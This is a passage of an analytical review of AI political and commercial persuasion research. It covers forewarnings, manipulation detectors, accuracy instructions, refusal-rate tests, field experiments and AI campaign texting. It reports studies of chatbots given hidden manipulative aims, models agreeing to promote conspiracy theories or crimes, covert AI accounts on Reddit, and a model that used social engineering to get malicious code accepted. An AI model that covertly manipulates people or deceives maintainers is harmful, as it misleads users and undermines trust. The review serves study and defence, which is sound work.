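Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the clearest evidence that only some warnings work. Their AI label made no difference, while a fuller notice that also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the chatbot's effect. The result for the label is firmer than a failure to find a difference, because the researchers set a margin in advance and the results rule out the label changing the effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

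The fuller notice appeared to protect people on all 60 issues, although the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average. People who saw it argued back more, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They did not become noticeably angrier or end the conversation sooner, and they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

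Only someone who knows the chatbot's instructions can give a notice like this. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that anyone could give. It explained in a few sentences that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

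In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Across both experiments, people who read a warning changed their views 48.1% less than people who did not, with an uncertainty range of 36.8% to 59.5%. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

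Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which offers some reassurance about Shevlane and Dafoe's worry that warnings also make people distrust true information.

The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the percentage makes the protection sound larger than it was. The percentage is also a little uncertain, because people with strong views tend to drift towards the middle when asked twice, and the researchers counted that drift as movement in the AI's direction. More importantly, people read the lesson in the same session as the conversation, so nobody knows whether a lesson at school or a public information campaign would still protect them weeks later.

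Warnings during a conversation may be more powerful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and people could click to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. These people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for the others.

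The interface worked so well partly because the chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use before each reply, and the interface read that record. The researchers had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, using 100 replies, but two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. A real manipulator would not disclose its tactics, so the 78% shows what a perfect detector could achieve rather than what is available today.

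Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a browser tool that works without the persuader's help, reading the conversation for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring a brand. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use such tactics. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards, compared with 53.7% with alerts during the chat.

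Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each alert significantly reduced this figure. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves, so the alerts seem to have made people more cautious without making them better at spotting manipulation.

Other warnings have failed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an ebook. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted those books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.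 *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which a writing assistant suggested slanted ways for 2,582 people to complete their sentences. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, and warnings before or after the task made no difference.

Shoppers may have had little reason to resist, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. People using the writing assistant had put the slanted opinions into their own sentences, which may make those opinions harder to disown. A political chatbot that openly argues against someone's view gives that person a reason to resist and a visible argument to resist. If this explanation is right, warnings will protect people best against the most obvious persuasion.

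### Accuracy rules and corrections

A company can also change the chatbot instead of warning its users. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI produced a lasting reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories. The result suggested that an AI with plenty of evidence might naturally lead people towards the truth.

In 2026, Costello and colleagues, a team that included all three, showed in experiments that the same kind of conversation can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. The table shows how far participants' belief moved on a 100-point scale.

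| Model | When arguing against the theory | When arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. The instruction to be accurate, which anyone could write in a minute, cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them about the same. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

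The accuracy instruction did not eliminate the effect, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model given this instruction still raised belief by 5.1 points. Fact-checkers would find little to correct in these conversations, and automatic monitors might not flag them either.

Corrections worked well. After the model with no safeguards had promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the second chatbot had access to the whole conversation and the first one's instructions. Victims of a covert campaign would probably wait much longer for a correction, if they got one at all.

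Costello and colleagues also found that people were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share of people willing to post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the models argued against it. When the models argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. If real posting follows the same pattern, false beliefs from a chatbot may spread less than the opinion scores suggest.

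The researchers told all four models in the newest experiment to promote the theories and allowed them to make up evidence. Unlike the other three, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. An effective fix therefore exists, and a company can give it to every user of its chatbot at once. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, that makes it much easier to spread than new locks, but it does nothing about models that attackers run themselves.

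### Whether publication improved the models

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that companies will fix it. The best record of how they have responded comes from repeated tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which measures whether a model agrees to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. It covers 600 claims, from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and incitement to violent crime. The model under test tries to persuade an AI playing a sceptical person, and a third AI judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. Because no human has to read the arguments, the researchers can test topics that would be unethical to test on people.

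The test exposed a gap in the companies' safeguards. Leading models nearly always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. The team's August 2025 summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, reports that even the cautious Claude Opus 4 made an attempt in around 30% of the most harmful cases. The researchers told Google about the worst results for Gemini 2.5, and Google quickly started working on them. A later version was over 50 percentage points less likely to try to persuade people on extreme subjects.

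In February 2026 the team tested newer models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed to promote the most harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro agreed nearly every time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate was about 90% on a setting that gave it little time to reason and 25% on one that gave it more. (The companies have since replaced all these models, so the results say more about how safeguards change than about current chatbots.)

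There is only weak evidence that publication caused the improvements. Gemini 2.5's willingness dropped after a private report to Google, which the researchers could have sent without publishing. Scores for successive versions of Gemini Pro also rose and fell on this test with no overall trend, so the drop may be partly due to chance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved after the first results came out, but the companies may already have been working on the problem. Their progress was also narrow at first, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories only 15 to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, still complied in 97% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues asked it to promote them.

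Publication did make it easier to notice when a company did worse than before. Kowal and colleagues compared their results with Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google said the model was more inclined to manipulate but that there was no evidence it was better at it. They pointed out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled in Google's figures, and that Google had too few data points to tell whether the increase was real. Outsiders could not have made that criticism if Google had published only its conclusion.

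The test is also cheap to repeat, so a company can hardly cite cost as a reason not to check its models. Inspect Evals' *APE*, the test's entry in a public library of AI tests that AISI helped set up, reports that running three models through all 600 claims in March 2026 cost about $16 and gave roughly the original results. An attacker could use the same test to find the model most willing to help, but could learn the same thing by asking each one, so publishing these results gives attackers little they couldn't get anyway.

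### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much protection a publication would have to bring about to offset the help it gives attackers. Suppose a propagandist's chatbot moves the average target 10 points. Researchers then publish an instruction that raises the effect to 12.7 points, the same 27% gain Hackenburg and colleagues got by telling models to lead with facts. The same research also leads to a warning about the chatbot's aim that cuts the effect by 52%, to about 6.1 points for people who receive it. The 52% comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the effect was 13.1 points with the AI label alone and 6.3 with the fuller notice.

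If *w* is the share of targets who receive the warning, the average effect returns to its old level when

1.27 × (1 − 0.52*w*) = 1, which gives *w* ≈ 0.41.

So about 41% of the targets must receive the warning for the two effects to cancel out. This figure is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Share who must receive the warning |
|---|---|
| As above | 41% |
| The warning cuts the effect by 48%, like Orchinik and Rand's | 44% |
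| Without the publication, attackers would have made half the gain anyway | 20% |
| The publication also leads to 50% more persuasive conversations | 91% |
| The published instruction gives no advantage, as Chen and colleagues found overall | 0% |

The number of new attackers a publication attracts matters most. Defenders can offset a modest improvement in technique fairly easily, but an influx of people who would otherwise never have tried is harder to offset. This is a reason to worry more about ready-made tools than about advice that existing propagandists could follow.

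The calculation overstates the benefit to defenders because it assumes the warning could reach anyone. The 52% reduction came from a notice showing people the chatbot's real instructions just before they used it. A company can show that notice, and a law can require an honest campaign to show it, but a covert persuader won't. If 70% of the persuasion came from covert operators, the average effect would be 7% higher than before publication even if everyone else showed the notice. Even at the calculated break-even point, the 59% of people who got no warning would be worse off, each moving 12.7 points instead of 10.

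It also treats the warning as entirely a result of publishing studies of AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand drew on forewarning research dating back to the 1970s, so someone might have designed a similar notice without seeing those studies.

Hiding its intent can also make a chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still well above the 22.4% for ordinary search, and people correctly identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time. Concealment may reduce persuasion less in politics, where the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed people's opinions despite instructions to hide their aim.

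Defences that don't need a covert persuader's cooperation are the most likely to work against it. A school or an election authority could teach Orchinik and Rand's short lesson, and people could install an independent monitor like the one Poonsiriwong and colleagues built. But a persuader could train its chatbot to get past a monitor that anyone can download, as some of Grover's articles got past its detector. And a lesson about chatbots is of little use to people who believe they are talking to another person.

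## Whether effects measured in experiments carry over to everyday life

In the break-even calculation, the propagandist's chatbot moved its average target 10 points. Figures like that come almost entirely from experiments that paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. If the same chatbot would move hardly anyone who was free to ignore it, a published technique is less useful to an attacker, companies can more safely disclose it, and warning the public is less urgent.

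### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the strongest evidence of AI's persuasive power. It covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments used the usual 100-point scale to compare an AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies.

The researchers tried hard to find skilled persuaders. They held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 survey participants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

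| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

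The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. So its advantage seems to come from how much it can say, and that depends on someone being willing to read it. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A survey can pay people to stay that long, but a campaign texting strangers can't count on them to do so.

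### Donations, petitions and votes

An opinion score might also overstate AI's power if people change their answers but not their behavior. The fourth experiment tested this with donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But the bonus was a small windfall from the study, and giving it away is easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

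*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required people to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

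The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Leading with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause and got signatures mainly from people who did, which is a plausible explanation for the difference. A company that tested only opinions could therefore miss how well its model mobilises people who already agree.

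Elections are a harder test, because voters have already heard many of the arguments. The *Nature* study that Rand helped lead, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), took place during real campaigns in three countries. Its shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters came from conversations of around six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*

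*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai published with the study, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. That figure is not directly comparable with the 3.9, which measures movement on an opinion scale. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments.

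### How quickly the effects fade

About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share, 36 to 42%, over the same period in their study of 707 issues.

In the expert comparison, researchers followed people for much longer, going back in September 2026 to 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

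An effect that lasts for months is good evidence that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Timing also matters a great deal. A conversation the day before a November election could change a vote, but the effect of the same conversation in January would probably have worn off by then unless the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

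Kalla tested repeated persuasion by a chatbot in a field experiment published in November 2026, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

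Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the stealth chatbot would have moved people by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 11. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

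Both results come from the same experiment, and the open conversation shows that people like these could be persuaded on this policy, so a stubborn audience can't explain the stealth chatbot's tiny effect. Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, whereas a survey experiment assigns them to one. Survey experiments therefore probably overstate the threat to democracy.

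The stealth result reflects both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. A less scrupulous operator could have the chatbot bring up the subject, which would increase exposure but also make users more likely to notice. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

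An effect of one percentage point could still matter. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly a thousand people, and an effect this small would be hard to distinguish from zero. But if it is real, it is about as large as the effect that Vargiu and Nai attribute to political advertising, and the company behind a popular assistant could influence many people this much without buying any advertising.

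### The cost of getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, an idea taken from the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in them receives the message. Outside experiments, campaigns normally have to pay for people's attention.

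To include both steps, the researchers estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds.

In survey experiments, a chatbot and a campaign video had about the same effect, roughly 5 percentage points after a month. Survey participants had to watch the video, but people on YouTube may not be paying attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in everyday life, and used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduced the effect to 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, persuading one voter would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

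The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, some offering a $1 reward and some not. They also priced conversations on the survey site Prolific.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
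| Chatbot advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

(In his essay on AI persuasion, Simon gives the top of the chatbot range as $75.)

The chatbot looks cheaper in a comparison that assumes the video loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and the chatbot loses none. The median expert thought the video would keep 14%, which would cut its cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between roughly $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal assumptions, and say that people recruited through Prolific did seem more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. However, three of the same researchers found in 2026 that newer chatbots beat campaign videos, which would lower the chatbot's cost. I would not base a policy on either one being cheaper.

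The response to the advertisements is firmer evidence, because the researchers counted it rather than assuming it. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar for a conversation, 73, or less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that the same response rate among 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but the estimate assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect on everyone who responded.

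### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon thinks persuasiveness is the easy part, and the hard parts are getting someone's attention and then shifting an opinion they already hold. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli goes further and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their time, may not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A canvasser first has to get people to listen. In one 2026 US midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters answered the campaign's AI text messages. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that even Rand, whose results helped cause the alarm, says chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is a high bar.

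People may also trust chatbots less outside experiments. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot becomes less convincing when people think it is politically biased. People are more likely to suspect bias in a campaign's own chatbot than in one they use in a neutral-looking survey window.

The opposing view is that AI assistants will remove the difficulty of reaching people, because people open them by choice. More than a billion people use AI, and they ask it about their work, health and money without anyone paying for an advertisement. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

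Some good evidence for this view comes from outside politics. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and their own finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economics barely changed. Nobody had told the assistant to win an argument, and people used its advice for a decision they had to make.

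In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by describing the other books less favourably, so the sponsored ones did not need much praise. People can also be influenced by a suggestion they don't accept. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that in experiments with slanted writing assistants, attitudes shifted even when the analysis included people who had not accepted the suggested text.

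Kalla's experiment is the most direct test of the assistant argument in politics, and it counts against the strong version. Participants already had the chatbot, so nobody needed to draw them to it, and the effect was still tiny. A persuader needs people to open an assistant and also to raise the relevant subject, as they do when they ask which book to buy but not when they ask for a pasta recipe. I therefore expect assistants to have the most influence on decisions people ask them for help with, such as purchases and savings, and less on political questions they rarely raise. That could change quickly if many voters began asking assistants how to vote.

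The exposure argument also has little bearing on an attacker who needs to convince one particular person, because it concerns mass persuasion. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes how a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering (tricks to win someone's cooperation) to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. A response rate of 1% would be far too low for that purpose, but a maintainer reads messages from strangers as part of the job. The institute says that examples like this show potential risks, not how effective AI influence is.

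Field evidence on covert persuasion is scarce partly because it is hard to collect ethically. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, without asking users for consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to users' inferred age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Users and moderators objected when they found out, and the preprint reporting the study was removed. The forum would have been an unusually favourable place for a persuader, since its members go there to have their views challenged.

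### What this means for publication

If the main obstacle is getting people's attention, better arguments help a propagandist less than most people in the debate assume. If people responded at the rate they did to Meta's one-dollar advertisement, and the chatbot moved those who talked to it by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.09 points. A published instruction that made the chatbot 27% more persuasive would raise that average to 0.11, while doubling the number of people who started talking to it would raise the average to 0.18.

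A company deciding what to withhold should therefore look closely at findings about engagement, such as which opening messages get strangers to reply or what keeps a user talking about politics for fifteen minutes. These findings could be more dangerous than a study of persuasion when used in mass campaigns, but they may seem more innocent, and a marketing department might publish them without considering the risk.

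The argument also implies that the public should worry more about AI companies, which already have an audience, than about outside propagandists, who have to find one. A company could also learn more about how its assistant affects people in ordinary use than any survey could show, because it runs the service and can compare versions over months. There is therefore less reason to hide persuasion techniques from outsiders who can't reach many people, and more reason to make companies tell someone how their products affect users' opinions.

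A company that publishes a large effect should describe the experiment that produced it. Readers need to know whether participants were paid, whether they knew the AI was trying to persuade them, how long they talked and when the researchers measured the result. Even careful researchers leave some of this out of the abstract, the part people are most likely to read. The abstract of the expert comparison includes the champion debaters and the threefold advantage in donations, but not that the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months. That result is in the body of the paper, which many reporters and legislators will not read.

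Publishing small effects is as important as publishing large ones. If an AI company had run Kalla's experiment, it could have reassured a regulator by reporting that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 1 percentage point, or impressed an advertiser by reporting that one conversation moved them by 21. Both statements would be true, but either alone would mislead. If companies release only their striking results, lawmakers will prepare for a threat larger than the real one, and propagandists will think the technique is more worth trying. Publishing a null result carries little risk by comparison. It may keep an attacker from wasting time on a method that doesn't work, but it may also persuade some attackers not to start.

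Companies could make selective reporting harder by preregistering their experiments, which means recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data. Kalla did this, as did the teams behind the expert comparison and the petition study. If a company put its plans on a public register, perhaps with the sensitive prompts removed, outsiders would know about each experiment and could ask for the result, even when the chatbot had hardly persuaded anyone.

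## How persuasion results have been used so far

Anyone can ask ChatGPT for a persuasive message, so someone who uses a chatbot to change people's minds may not have learned anything from a published study. To show that a publication helped, an investigator would need a citation, a prompt or dataset that matches the published one, or an account from someone who worked on the campaign. Even someone who clearly copied a study might have had the same idea without it.

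Some uses of persuasion results are also easier to detect than others. Academics cite the work they draw on and vendors tend to advertise what they use, but covert operators hide their methods. The known uses will therefore look more benign than the full set, and a lack of known malicious uses is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Researchers who built on earlier results

Other persuasion researchers are the best-documented users of persuasion findings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave its AI the "information-provision" instruction because the 2025 study of 707 issues had found it most effective, and recruited competitive debaters because earlier work suggested that fact-heavy conversations change minds. However, most of the researchers had worked on the 2025 study and would have known its results even if they had not been published. Chen and colleagues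 and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are better examples of researchers relying on publication, because they had not worked on the study and took the instruction from the published paper.

Researchers have used Anthropic's 2024 dataset in more varied ways. At least four teams have worked with it besides Dalmiere and colleagues, who trained a model on it. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses 2,757 of the dataset's 3,939 samples to train models to predict how strongly a reader would agree with a claim after reading an argument for it. *Persuasion Index* (2026) combines the dataset with several others to analyse what makes a text persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* merges the dataset with three collections of human arguments to build the benchmark for its small persuaders. *ToMAP* (2025), which trains persuaders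 to anticipate an opponent's views, uses 75 items from the dataset to check its model.

Three of the five teams were building models that persuade, and a fourth was building a predictor that could help someone choose between drafts. All five published their work, and none was running a campaign. But a propagandist would want the dataset for much the same reasons. Its licence forbids commercial use, which might deter a commercial vendor but would not stop a covert operator.

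Anthropic's dataset is also small compared with what was already public. *ToMAP* trained its model on about 18,200 items from the Reddit debate forum r/ChangeMyView and also drew on a collection of more than 380,000 arguments from debate websites, so someone looking for training data had many other sources. Anthropic's dataset added ratings from the same reader before and after each argument, which are harder to find.

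### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used chatbots to talk to voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly by text message. In July, NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, had helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations.

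Nobody knows the total, because many candidates keep quiet about it. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that some don't want to share their "secret sauce" and that nobody is sure how the public will react.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, was one candidate who did talk. He was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots as another way to make people feel listened to, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and use them to record what voters care about. Only some campaigns also instruct the chatbots to change voters' minds.

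Accounts of how many people reply vary widely. The highest figure comes from the trade press. *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (Missey, 2026) describes a campaign that texts 100,000 people and has to handle 20,000 replies.

| Where the figure comes from | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| A trade writer's illustration | Replies to 100,000 texts | 20% |
| Vector Political's estimate, given to NPR | People who reply | 5–10% |
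| Vector Political's estimate, given to NPR | Repliers who exchange ten or more texts | 10–20% |
| One campaign's report to CBS News, as Tadepalli relays it | Targeted voters who reply | 1.7% |
| The same campaign, as Tadepalli relays it | Repliers who stay engaged for an hour or more | 10–20% |

The 20% is an example, not a measurement. Vector Political has a commercial interest in its figures, and the 1.7% describes a single campaign. The company's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages amount to only about one conversation per hundred messages. That fits a reply rate of 5 to 10% if the company texted each person several times, if its message total includes those sent within conversations, or if it doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

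None of these figures measures persuasion. A voter who texts back "stop" has replied.

The vendors do not seem to cite the experiments as proof that their products work. In NPR's report they talk about speed, languages and response rates, and none of them mentions a persuasion study. Missey, who writes about building tools in this field, doesn't mention one either. Journalists and think tanks have made the connection instead. CBS News reported that early research suggests the approach can work, citing a recent journal study. When the *Nature* and *Science* papers came out, Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) reported in the New York Times that AI could play a growing role in campaigns, including the coming midterms. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, presents the two studies as a challenge to campaigns' reliance on emotional appeals,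 because calm, evidence-based conversation worked better.

Campaign staff could therefore easily have heard about the findings, but the vendors describe methods that look rather unlike the published ones. The head of Convos told NPR that its bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Missey recommends building rapport before asking for a donation or a click. The AI that beat the debaters did so with long replies full of facts. The vendors' habits seem more likely to come from years of sending campaign texts, where a long message is easy to ignore, than from the research. But a vendor could still have copied the research and opened with a short greeting, saving the facts for later.

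Disclosure may matter more in campaign texts than it did in the experiments. People in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew the information on the AI label, but a voter who gets a friendly text in a candidate's voice may not know that it came from an AI. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the sender is a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company that objects to AI texting on ethical grounds, told NPR that a disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better" but defeat its original purpose.

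Campaigns also spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. Tadepalli, citing the Wesleyan Media Project, puts the midterm total at $187 million or more, about 90% of it from Republicans. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing toward Republicans.

That is a weak test of AI persuasion, because polling errors have many causes and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. It is an even weaker test of whether publishing persuasion findings helps campaigns, because an experiment on nine-minute conversations is of little use to people making video advertisements, even if they make them with AI.

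### Influence operations

Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including ones run from Russia, China and Iran. The first report covered five operations. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, meaning none gained traction with real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

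These failures fit the view that getting attention is the main obstacle. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of publishing the 2025 study, which came out after that first report, so an operator in early 2024 could not have copied its instruction to lead with facts.

Tadepalli gives a more recent example. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind. The doubt is reasonable, but nobody measured the accounts' effect, and an operation that did work might be harder to spot.

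The expert comparison cites reports that some covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, which brings them closer to what the experiments test. None of these accounts shows that an operator used prompts from published persuasion research or trained a model on its data.

Companies that run chatbots could check whether propagandists use published prompts, because they can read the prompts of the accounts they ban. OpenAI could search those prompts for the wording of the eight published instructions from the 2025 study and report what it found. A match would be about the best evidence possible on whether publishing prompts helps propagandists. Finding no match would prove less, since a propagandist can rephrase an instruction in seconds, and one who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with any company.

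### Public bodies and debunking chatbots

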